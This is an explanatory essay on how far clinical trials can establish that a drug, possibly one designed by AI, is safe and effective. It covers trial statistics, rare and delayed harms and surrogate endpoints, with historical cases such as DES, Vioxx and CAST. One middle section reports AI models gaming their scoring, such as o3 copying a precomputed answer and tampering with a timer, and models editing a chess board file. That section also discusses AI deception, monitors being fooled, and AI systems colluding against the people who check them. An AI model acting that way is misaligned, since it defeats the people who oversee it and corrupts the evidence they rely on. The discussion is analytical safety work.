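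The example also shows roughly how accurate a simulator would need to be. KSL reports that regulators approve around 12 per cent of drug candidates. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 candidates work, and that a simulator correctly classifies five-sixths of the drugs that work and five-sixths of those that don't. It would pass 100 of the drugs that work and about 147 of those that don't, so a drug that passed would have a 41 per cent chance of working. That is much higher than 12 per cent but still just short of 43 per cent.

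Drugs about to enter phase 3 have better prospects. Teslo's average success rate of 57.8 per cent is above the threshold, while the 25 to 30 per cent in the FDA's public guide is below it. But few drugs that pass phase 3 halve the death rate, and the threshold for a drug with a modest benefit is far higher than either figure.

Doctors might also use the drug while the trial is running. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 patients join the trial, half of them on placebo, and the other 8,000 take the drug immediately. If *p* is 30 per cent, this saves about 5,500 lives over ten years, compared with 4,900 if only trial patients get the drug at first and 3,900 if doctors skip the trial. Skipping the trial saves the most lives only if *p* exceeds about 86 per cent. However, it would be hard to persuade patients to accept a half chance of a placebo when they could get the drug from their own doctor.

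### Consent and right-to-try laws

One patient's interests can differ from those of patients as a group. In the example, a patient who takes the drug when *p* is 30 per cent lowers her risk of dying this year from 40 to about 36 per cent. That is a sensible choice for her, but if every patient made it and nobody ran the trial, more people would die over the decade.

Some people think a dying patient's consent should be enough to allow an untested treatment. The US Congress partly accepted this in the Right to Try Act of 2018. The Act covers patients with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted the approved treatments and can't join a trial of the drug. They must consent in writing, and the drug must have completed phase 1 and still be in active development. They don't need the FDA's permission, but the company can refuse to supply the drug. The Act changed less than its name suggests,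 because patients could already ask for untested drugs through the FDA's expanded access programme, and the agency grants nearly all such requests.

The Act is open only to patients who can't join a trial. This helps to protect trials, because people can't use the Act to avoid a placebo. The phase 1 condition means that nobody can use the Act to get a newly designed molecule based on a prediction alone. Montana extended its law in 2023 to patients who aren't terminally ill, but kept the phase 1 condition.

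Weak evidence also limits how informed a patient's consent can be. She can agree to a risk that nobody has measured, as long as her doctor tells her that it is unmeasured. But if the doctor tells her that an AI system is "90 per cent confident", and nobody has checked how often such predictions come true, she may think the risk is small when its size is unknown.

### Joseph Coates

Existing drugs are much easier to get, because US doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. Joseph Coates, who lives in Washington state, was dying of POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, and was too sick for a stem cell transplant that might have put it into remission. His girlfriend emailed David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, who by the next morning had suggested a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids.

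The combination came from an AI model that looks for new uses for existing drugs, according to Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die*. The newspaper account in OODAloop's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die* reports that nobody had tested the combination against Coates's disorder. Coates began to respond within a week, was well enough for a transplant after four months, and is now in remission.

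His recovery shows that a patient this sick can improve on these drugs and survive them. The timing is also evidence that they helped, because he had been getting steadily worse and then improved within days. His case doesn't show how many other patients would respond or which of the drugs helped, and the transplant probably contributed to the remission. It also doesn't show that the AI model was necessary, since a specialist might have thought of the same combination.

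How much we can learn from such a case depends on the cases we don't hear about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposed combination has a 10 per cent chance of being good, and that 60 per cent of patients recover on a good combination and 5 per cent on a bad one. If doctors pick one patient in advance and she recovers, the chance that the combination is good rises to 57 per cent. But if 20 patients try it and the public hears only that somebody recovered, the chance rises to just 15 per cent, because at least one of the 20 would probably recover even on a bad combination.

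More patients are likely to use AI to look for treatments. MDLinx's *Could AI have spotted this case of multiple myeloma earlier?* describes a man named Brown who used an AI tool to investigate his blood cancer, consulted several specialists, and now takes a drug combination that has not been through full trials. If doctors registered each AI suggestion before treatment began and reported every outcome, including deaths, researchers could at least count the failures and decide which combinations deserve a trial.

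## The view that an AI designer calls for extra checks

Suppose two pills get the same excellent result in a three-year trial. Chemists designed one, and a powerful AI system designed the other. If only trial results matter, doctors should trust the pills equally. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to stop AI systems from causing harm, would be more wary of the AI's pill, because they worry about systems that do well on every test people set and still produce results nobody wanted.

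Most of these researchers write about AI in general, so their arguments have to be adapted to drug K. Heidari and Mohseni come closest to making the argument about medicine. They assume that AI is better than people at science, but not that it shares people's values. An AI system that has been accurate so far may become inaccurate in a new field, or may pursue goals that people don't have. To rule this out, they say, people need a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked. This reason for caution would be weaker if researchers found a way to make AI pursue human goals and could verify that it worked.

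### Three ways a design can go wrong

The AI system might make an unintentional error, such as predicting that drug K protects kidneys when the pill actually does nothing, or failing to predict that it poisons the liver. Trials are good at catching such errors. If the pill does nothing, the two groups do equally well, and if it often poisons the liver, blood tests show the damage. The system didn't choose the error to get past the trial, so there is no special reason for the error to involve something the trial doesn't measure.

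Another possibility is that the system optimises for the endpoint at the expense of everything else. Suppose engineers built it to find the molecule that most reduces death and dialysis within three years. Nothing in that goal favours a molecule that keeps patients well in year six, or one that leaves them able to think clearly. If some molecules do better on the endpoint by making something else worse, the search will tend to find them. This involves no deception, since the system has done what its builders asked. The trial uses the same endpoint as the search, so it will confirm the benefit and may miss the harm.

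Finally, the system might have aims of its own and deceive people about what a treatment does. Then any harm would be where the system expected people not to look. Nobody has shown that a drug-design system has done this.

A simple calculation shows why the designer can matter even after a good trial. Suppose 1,000 possible molecules would all pass drug K's trial, and 20 of them would seriously harm patients after it ended. A designer who was equally likely to pick any of the 1,000 would have a 2 per cent chance of picking a harmful one. Now let *h* be the harmful share, here 0.02, and suppose the designer is *w* times as likely to pick any given harmful molecule as any given safe one. Then:

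*P(harmful | passed the trial) = wh / (wh + 1 − h)*

| How the designer chooses | *w* | Chance that the pill is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to avoid harmful molecules | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Is equally likely to pick any molecule | 1 | 2% |
| Somewhat favours harmful molecules | 10 | 17% |
| Strongly favours harmful molecules | 100 | 67% |

People can't estimate *w* from the trial, because all 1,000 molecules pass, so they have to rely on what they know about the designer. An AI system could well be safer than a chemist, for example if its builders trained it to avoid long-term harm. The case for extra checks is that nobody yet knows whether *w* is high or low for such systems, whereas regulators have decades of experience with drugs that people designed.

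### Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

If people can easily check what an AI system produces, they don't need to know much about the system. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two examples of work that is easy to check. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but people can quickly see whether the site works.

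Checking Drug K was slow and expensive, but it took less insight than designing it. An AI system might propose the molecule in an afternoon, while the trial took three years and 2,000 patients. The researchers who ran the trial, though, didn't need to know how to design a kidney drug.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, doubts that checking is usually easy. Looking at the things he has bought, such as his keyboard, fridge and water bottle, he thinks most have flaws that make his life worse and would be worth paying to fix. He didn't know to look for these flaws when he bought the products, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same problem. He contrasts this with the view he attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that solutions are generally easy to check.

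A comment below Wentworth's essay gives the example of a medical paper about what controls inflammation during skull surgery. A reader could look for invented data or signs that the researchers had picked the analysis that suited them, but couldn't reliably tell from that paper alone whether the result was right.

Other commenters defend delegation. One says that if a product works in tests and does nothing strange, that is already significant evidence in its favour, and that people who distrust an AI system can give it only tasks whose results are easy to check. Another points out that the dangerous outputs are those people feel sure about despite having overlooked something, while outputs they can't judge are not very dangerous, because they can reject them or ask for an explanation.

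Much of this disagreement seems to be about different questions. A trial can test whether drug K reduces death and dialysis over three years. It is much harder to find out whether the drug causes any serious harm, because nobody can list every possible harm and test for it. But once someone names a specific harm, researchers can usually design a study to look for it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike makes a similar point about computer code. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but if another AI system points to a possible bug, they can check much more easily whether it is real. Reviewers could likewise ask several AI systems how drug K might cause harm, then test the most plausible suggestions.

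### Asking an AI system what it knows

A system that can predict what a trial will measure may also contain information about what the trial won't measure. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could extract such information. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, people judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions with the best-looking video. Those actions might protect the diamond, but they might instead let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The video would look equally good in each case.

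More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find actions that fool them all. They also think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

They would prefer to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. To predict the video correctly, it must in some sense have worked out that the camera would be tampered with. So engineers could add a part that answers questions, called a reporter, and train it on simple cases where people know the right answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in training: one that translates what the system has worked out into words, and one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when people are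 fooled, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021.

Engineers might train an AI system to answer questions about the side effects of well-studied drugs, then ask it whether a new drug has harms that the trial would miss. The system might report what it has worked out about the drug, or it might report what a good reviewer would conclude from the trial, and its record on well-studied drugs wouldn't show which it was doing.

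The comparison with the vault is weaker in one respect, because drug K's trial counted deaths. A camera shows only a picture of the diamond, which can be false, and a surrogate endpoint such as urine protein can mislead in the same way. Counting deaths is much closer to checking the diamond itself, since a drug can't make a dead patient appear alive. The count doesn't cover harms the trial didn't measure, including those too rare or too slow to show up in it.

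### Evidence that AI systems exploit their scoring

AI systems have repeatedly found ways to score well without doing what people wanted. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described several cases involving OpenAI's o3 model. In one, o3 was asked to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it as its own, and interfered with the software's timer. METR later asked the model ten times whether this kind of behaviour was what the user intended, and its answer was no every time. That year, Palisade Research also reported that some models, when told to beat a strong chess program, edited the file that recorded where the pieces were.

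These cases show that a system can exploit its score even though it can say, when asked, that people wouldn't want this. But they are very different from drug design, because the models could access the software or files that decided their score, whereas a system that proposes a molecule can't change the records of who died in a trial.

A closer comparison is with the computer models that score molecules before anyone makes them. In 2019, Philipp Renz and colleagues trained one model on half of a set of laboratory data and let AI systems search for molecules that it scored highly. They then scored the same molecules with a second model, trained on the other half. As the search went on, the first model's scores rose well above the second's, which suggested that the search was partly exploiting quirks of the first model. In 2022, Maxime Langevin and colleagues disputed this explanation, arguing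 that the two models' scores had differed from the start and that the search hadn't caused the gap.

Even if Renz was right, trials can deal with this problem. A molecule that scores well only because of a quirk in a computer model will fail in patients, just as one chosen through an honest error would. A system that exploited the trial itself would be a greater worry, but it would have to predict quite accurately how patients would do on the trial's endpoint. Most current systems learn from tests on cells and animals, so they probably can't do this well. The concern would grow if developers built the accurate predictors that people hope will replace some trials.

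### Replies to the argument

An obvious reply is that any laboratory can analyse a molecule's structure without the AI system. A pill also can't detect when monitoring ends and act differently afterwards, though software might be able to. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to mislead people, so its behaviour in tests may not show what it is like. That is a much greater concern for an opaque dosing policy than for a pill.

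But Drug K's chemists can know its structure without knowing what it does. Yudkowsky gives the similar example of showing someone from the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. They still wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because the machine uses laws of physics they don't know.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that people can't tell whether an advanced AI's output will have good consequences by inspecting it, because the output affects a world they only partly understand. A trial doesn't depend on such inspection, because researchers give the pill to a thousand people and see what happens to them. Yudkowsky also has in mind plans with enormous consequences that people might be able to carry out only once, whereas researchers can test drug K in stages and regulators can withdraw it later.

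Another reply is that people run the trials. If an AI system designs drug K but independent researchers choose the endpoint, assign the patients at random and analyse the results, the system has few ways to influence the outcome. This is a good reply as long as people keep doing that work. Heidari and Mohseni point out that earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can take over the whole cycle of research, including the checks that would expose its mistakes.

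Companies also optimise for endpoints, and some have hidden harm. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA. Regulators have learned to work with companies that want their drugs to look good, so the same rules may be enough for AI. But an AI system can search far more molecules than chemists can, so it has more chances to find one that does well on the endpoint for the wrong reason. The threat of fines and prison also gives people a reason to be honest, and it isn't clear that anything similar would work on an AI system. The company that sells the drug would still be liable, which gives it a reason to check.

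Finally, many current design models are narrow tools. A program that proposes molecules to fit a protein has no evident aims and no knowledge of the FDA or of trials, so it is hard to see how it could deceive anyone. The worry about optimisation remains, because a search can exploit an endpoint without having any aims. Deception becomes a more reasonable worry when a general-purpose AI system plans the research, uses the narrow tools and writes the reports.

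### Extra checks and what they would cost

**Independent laboratories.** Laboratories with no connection to the designer could make drug K from its formula, confirm its structure and repeat the tests in cells and animals. This would expose false or mistaken data from the earlier tests, but not harms that those tests can't detect. It would probably be cheap compared with a phase 3 trial. If the work delayed approval by six months, the trial results suggest that about 40 more of every thousand patients waiting for drug K would die or go onto dialysis. Laboratories could avoid this delay by doing the work during the trial.

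After the molecule is final, independent researchers could choose additional outcomes for the trial to measure, such as memory, bone strength or heart function. The AI could not then design a molecule to do well on the measured outcomes at the expense of all others, because some of those outcomes would not have been chosen yet. An AI system trained on the medical literature could predict the usual choices, so the researchers might draw some outcomes at random from a long list. They could still publish their choices before the first patient enrolled.

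The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose the researchers add 20 unrelated outcomes and treat a result as a warning if it would occur by chance one time in 20. Even if drug K is harmless, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one warning. They could use a threshold 20 times stricter for each outcome, but would then need about 90 per cent more patients to be as likely to detect a harm of a given size.

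Researchers could follow the trial's patients for another five years. If regulators withheld drug K during that time, and the yearly risks stayed the same, about 350 more of every thousand waiting patients would die or go onto dialysis. That delay is very hard to justify for a disease this serious. Even a 17 per cent chance that the pill would eventually kill everyone who took it would mean 170 expected deaths per thousand. That is fewer than the 350 bad outcomes from waiting, if dialysis counts as equal to death. For a hay fever pill, waiting would harm patients much less, and a small chance of serious harm from the pill might be a good reason to wait.

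Regulators could instead approve drug K and require the follow-up afterwards. This would mostly cost money, but the evidence would be weaker because patients in the placebo group would want the real pill once it was on sale, and researchers would lose the randomized comparison.

**Review by other AI systems.** Asking other AI systems to look for possible harms, as Leike's approach suggests, would cost very little, but testing their suggestions would be expensive, and many would be wrong. Systems that learned from the same data might also share the same blind spots. MIRI's essay raises the more extreme possibility that sufficiently advanced systems would cooperate against the people who set one to check the other. People would therefore need to test important suggestions in a laboratory, and shouldn't treat the pill as proven safe just because the systems found no harms.

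The case for these checks depends on what the AI system did. If a narrow tool proposed drug K and people did everything else, it would probably be enough to repeat the laboratory tests and follow patients after approval. If one general-purpose system designed the pill, chose the endpoint and analysed the results, regulators would have good reason to require a new trial that other people designed and ran, even though it could take another three years.

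## What a clinical trial can miss

Drug K's trial leaves several questions open, and most of them would be open even if a chemist had designed the pill.

A successful trial establishes an average effect on the measured outcome, in the patients who enrolled, during the follow-up period. In drug K's trial, the pill lowered the risk of death or dialysis within three years from 30 to 6 per cent. Researchers can't observe the effect on any single patient, because nobody can both take the pill and not take it. But Deaton and Cartwright explain in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that random assignment lets researchers estimate the average of these effects with hardly any assumptions. The estimate is the average outcome in one group minus the average in the other.

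An average can combine help for some patients with harm to others. Leaving chance aside, the pill prevented 240 more bad outcomes than it caused among the thousand patients who took it. Only 60 of them died or went onto dialysis, so it can't have caused more than 60 bad outcomes, and it must have prevented between 240 and 300. We can infer much less about a weak drug. If it lowered the risk from 30 to 28 per cent, the trial's results would look the same whether it had saved 20 patients and harmed nobody or saved 300 and harmed 280.

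### Rare harms

Suppose that *n* patients take a drug and none of them has liver failure. The risk might still be above zero. If each patient has a risk *p*, the chance that all *n* escape is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, we can set this chance to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is very close to *−p*, so:

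*p ≈ 3/n*

Under the rule of three, if none of *n* patients has an adverse event, the event's true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for any *n* above 30. The paper addresses surgeons, some of whom claimed that no patient had died in their series of keyhole operations. If a surgeon has done 100 operations without a death, we can rule out only a death rate above about 3 per cent. The same would be true of an AI system that had planned 100 operations without a death.

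If a treatment harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that treats 3,000 patients has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰).

| Patients who take the drug | Highest likely risk if no cases occur | Chance of at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 63% |
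| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

Most trials that approvals depend on are near the top of this table. MDedge reports that these trials typically enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

Even if a patient falls ill during a trial, researchers may not be able to tell that the drug caused it. Suppose one person in a thousand would get a certain illness during the trial without the drug, and the drug doubles that risk. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

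A larger trial is more likely to detect a rare harm, but it would often have to be impractically large. Following the same patients for longer helps little if the harm occurs in the first few weeks. Monitoring after approval is usually better, because a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients would produce about 100 cases among a million. Evidence about how a treatment works can suggest which harms to look for, but it can't show how often an unexpected one occurs.

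One unexpected death in 10,000 patients might be enough to reject a hay fever pill, but it would hardly affect the decision on drug K, which treats a much more serious disease.

### Delayed harms

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed to it, including the children exposed in the womb.

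The harm appeared in the daughters of women who had taken DES. Doctors in Boston began to see young women with clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix almost unknown at their age. UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* describes how researchers compared the mothers of eight patients with mothers whose daughters didn't have the cancer. Seven of the eight had taken DES early in pregnancy, and almost none of the others had. The researchers published this in 1971, and the FDA soon told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

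An ordinary trial would have had little chance of revealing the link between DES and this cancer. About one exposed daughter in a thousand gets the cancer, usually between the ages of 15 and 25. A trial in which 1,000 pregnant women took DES would have produced about 500 daughters. Even if researchers had followed them all for 25 years, the chance of seeing at least one case would have been only about 40 per cent. In a much larger study, the National Cancer Institute reported three cases among 4,500 exposed daughters followed from 1978 to 1992.

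DES is a poor example of a drug that passed its trials and then did harm, because studies in the 1950s found that it didn't prevent miscarriage. Many doctors kept prescribing it anyway. If regulators had required proof that it worked, as the FDA has since 1962, they could have prevented much of the harm without knowing that DES caused cancer.

Nobody can hold back a useful drug for 25 years to check for delayed harm, but researchers can keep records of who took it and follow up later. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* describes a 1978 study of breast cancer among 693 mothers who had been in a DES trial in Chicago more than 25 years earlier. Such follow-up can last for decades. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) were still measuring the risk as the daughters of women who took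 DES grew older.

Monitoring caught the cancer caused by DES because it was so unusual in young women. If DES had slightly raised the rate of a common cancer in old age, doctors might never have noticed. Chemists had made DES to act like oestrogen, but knowing this didn't protect anyone.

### Harms found after approval

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. The FDA approved it in 1999. The next year, Merck's trial of about 8,000 patients found that rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, but patients who took it had about four times as many heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

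In a different trial, researchers gave rofecoxib or a placebo to about 2,600 people for up to three years to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug because of this risk in September 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

Doctors' reports of side effects could hardly have shown whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. The drugs' known mechanisms didn't settle the question either. Naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, which could protect the heart, while rofecoxib suppresses a substance that helps prevent clots, which could harm it. It took a long trial against placebo to show that rofecoxib was dangerous.

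Few drugs end up like rofecoxib, but many turn out to have risks that were unknown when regulators approved them. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a count of safety events among 222 new drugs that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. According to Fricker, a reporter for ecancer, they found 123 events: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and 59 safety announcements. About 31 per cent of the drugs had at least one such event within ten years, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years. In most cases doctors kept using the drug, with better information about its risks, so these figures don't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes.

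Later counts vary with what researchers include. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* finds safety actions for 69 per cent of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Most of these actions added to the ordinary warnings on the label. Six drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* finds some safety change for 69 per cent of the rare-disease drugs it covers and a serious one for 14.5 per cent. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that companies withdrew 19 of 528 new drugs in Canada for safety reasons.

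Companies must legally report harms after a drug is approved, but these reports are hard to interpret without a comparison group. South Korea long required companies to study patients who were taking their new drugs. None of the 24 studies examined in *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* had such a group, so they couldn't show whether patients on the drug did worse than similar patients on something else. To tell whether a drug causes a common illness such as a heart attack, regulators need either a second trial or medical records that cover people who don't take the drug.

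### Surrogate endpoints

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. In 2008, the FDA provisionally approved it for use with chemotherapy in advanced breast cancer. In the main trial, adding the drug roughly doubled the time before patients' cancer got worse or they died, from about six months to more than 11. Doctors call this time progression-free survival, and here it served as a surrogate for living longer or better. But patients on bevacizumab did not clearly live longer.

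The FDA made the approval conditional on further trials. In those trials, bevacizumab delayed progression by only about one to three months, and again patients didn't live longer. Some had serious side effects, including bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or bowel. The FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011, although bevacizumab stayed on the market for other cancers. European regulators looked at much the same evidence but continued to allow one of the combinations for breast cancer.

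A surrogate can mislead because a drug may affect patients in ways that the surrogate doesn't measure. Suppose slower tumour growth saves five patients in a hundred while side effects kill five others. Scans would show a clear improvement, but just as many patients would die as without the drug. A drug can even improve the surrogate and do more harm than good. In one large trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

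A larger trial with the same surrogate outcome would measure the surrogate more precisely, but it still wouldn't show whether the treatment affects what matters, such as deaths. To show that, researchers need to follow enough patients for long enough to detect a difference.

Knowing how a drug works can help people decide which surrogates to trust, but not reliably. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites the leukaemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved blood counts. Scientists understood very well how it worked, by blocking the abnormal protein that drives one type of leukaemia, and deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the change is visible in national statistics. But scientists also had a good account of how bevacizumab worked, and breast tumours can often grow despite losing the signal that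 it blocks.

### Useless drugs that succeed by luck

Regulators usually count a trial as successful if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so well. If researchers ran one trial on each of 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 would succeed. If they then ran a second trial on those 25, fewer than one would be likely to succeed again:

*1,000 × 0.025 = 25*

*25 × 0.025 ≈ 0.6*

The FDA traditionally asked for two successful trials, but AP (2026) reported in February that it planned to make one the default. Prasad and Makary, senior FDA officials at the time, announced the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They accept the arithmetic behind requiring two trials but think it applies to companies that test inert substances, while modern developers usually know a lot about how a drug works before the final trial. They would require one good trial plus confirmatory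 evidence, which can come from the drug's mechanism, animal studies, related drugs or ordinary medical care. They add that a second trial costs between $30 million and $150 million and can take years.

Whether they are right depends on how many of the drugs that reach the final trial actually work. If a trial detects 90 per cent of the drugs that work, the chance that a successful drug is a real one is:

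| Share of candidates that work | After one successful trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 1% | 27% | 93% |

At present, useless drugs that pass trials by chance are a modest problem. According to the FDA's public guide, 25 to 30 per cent of drugs get through phase 3, which would mean that about 93 or 94 per cent of those that pass do work. But suppose companies now test 100 candidates, ten of which work, and AI systems add 900 useless ones. If each candidate had one trial, about nine good drugs would still pass, but the number of useless drugs that pass would rise from about two to 25.

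AI could also add good drug candidates. If it produced ten times as many candidates of the same quality, patients would get ten times as many good drugs, and the proportion of mistakes wouldn't change. The danger arises when candidates are cheap to produce but lower in quality, and trials are cheap enough to run on all of them.

Mechanistic evidence helps here if it separates drugs that work from drugs that don't. A test that raised the share of working candidates from 1 to 10 per cent would raise the chance that a drug with a single successful trial really works from 27 to 80 per cent. A plausible story alone helps much less, since most failed drugs had one. An AI system with a long record of successful designs could raise the share just as well, even if nobody could explain its choices.

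The 2.5 per cent figure also holds only if chance is the only source of error. Prasad and Makary point out that even four trials can all mislead if they compare a drug with an outdated treatment or use a poor endpoint. Deaton and Cartwright warn that the usual statistical test can go wrong when a treatment has an enormous effect on a few people, since the result then depends heavily on which group those people are in. This is less of a risk when researchers count deaths than when they average something like days in hospital.

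Drug K's result was almost certainly not luck, so a second trial would mainly protect against fraud or a hidden flaw in the first. The FDA might still ask for one, because Prasad and Makary say a drug with a "nebulous" mechanism may need more than one trial. They may have meant drugs with vague or scattered effects, but a reviewer could easily apply the word to a drug whose mechanism nobody can explain.

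The future of the FDA's single-trial policy is uncertain. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced it. Makary has since left, and Prasad apparently has too, since the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *One and Done*, refers to the posts he held "then". Their successors could return to the old default of two trials.

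### Patients who weren't in the trial

Trials commonly exclude pregnant women, children and people with other serious illnesses. They may also exclude very old people, or anyone taking drugs that could interact with the new one. These exclusions protect people who might be at special risk and make the results easier to interpret. Other people never join because they live too far from the hospital or can't take time off work. Those who do join often get more attention than ordinary patients, and staff may remind them to take their pills.

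Deaton and Cartwright argue that the average effect found in a trial applies only to the people in it unless there is a reason to extend it to others. Most causes, they say, work only when certain other conditions, called support factors, are also present. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if there is also something like faulty wiring. Similarly, a drug may work only in patients with a certain gene, diet or form of the disease, and these may be more common in one population than in another.

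Suppose drug K completely protects patients whose kidney disease involves inflammation and does nothing for the rest. If 80 per cent of the trial's patients had inflammation, the average reduction in risk would be:

*0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 24 percentage points*

This is what the trial found. In a country where only 30 per cent of patients have inflammation, the same pill would reduce the risk by nine points, even though the trial had no flaws.

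If researchers knew that inflammation mattered, they could measure drug K's effect separately in patients with and without it, then recalculate the average for the new country's mix of patients. Deaton and Cartwright note that this works only if researchers have identified all the factors that matter and measured them in both places. This is one of the best arguments for learning how the drug works, because otherwise researchers may not know what to measure. Deaton and Cartwright compare someone who extends a result without understanding it to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which has learned from long experience to expect food when the farmer comes each morning, but one day he comes to kill it.

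Enrolling a wider range of patients in a trial would help much more than enrolling more patients of the same kind. Researchers could see whether the pill worked in older patients, in other countries and in people with several illnesses, without needing to know why. Deaton and Cartwright accept that a drug may sometimes work in the same way everywhere, so a new trial for every group would be excessive. After approval, monitoring could reveal whether patients in some places were doing worse than expected.

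They also think a patient should ask how a new drug is supposed to work and whether it has helped people like her. If her doctor says only that a trial proved it works, they advise her to find another doctor. That advice seems too harsh for drug K. For a patient much like those in the trial, the pill has at least a 24 per cent chance of preventing death or dialysis and at most a 6 per cent chance of causing it. They also admit that following the average sometimes works better than relying on a doctor's judgment about one patient.

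Their advice is more useful to someone the trial excluded, such as a kidney patient who also has severe liver disease. Her doctor can't assume that those percentages apply to her. If her kidneys are failing quickly, it might still be reasonable to try drug K at a low dose, with frequent blood tests.

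## Whether human understanding adds to a trial

Deaton and Cartwright advise patients to ask how a new drug is supposed to work. The answer is useful only if drugs with convincing explanations are more likely to help, and doctors have often had convincing explanations that were wrong.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths. One of them, flecainide, won FDA approval in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, early safety data had already linked it to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease.

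The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Patients first tried flecainide or one of two similar drugs, encainide and moricizine. For the comparison, researchers kept only the patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

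In 1989, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch gives the totals after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients who took the drugs, 8.3 per cent died, compared with 3.5 per cent of those who did not, so the drugs killed about 48 of every thousand patients who took them. The researchers later stopped testing moricizine too, again because of extra deaths.

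In their 1991 report, the investigators wrote that it was still unknown why the drugs killed people. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) mentions one theory, that the drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, which may let a signal circle back and set off further beats. It also describes a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a different channel in heart cells. In that trial, 5.0 per cent of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1 per cent on placebo.

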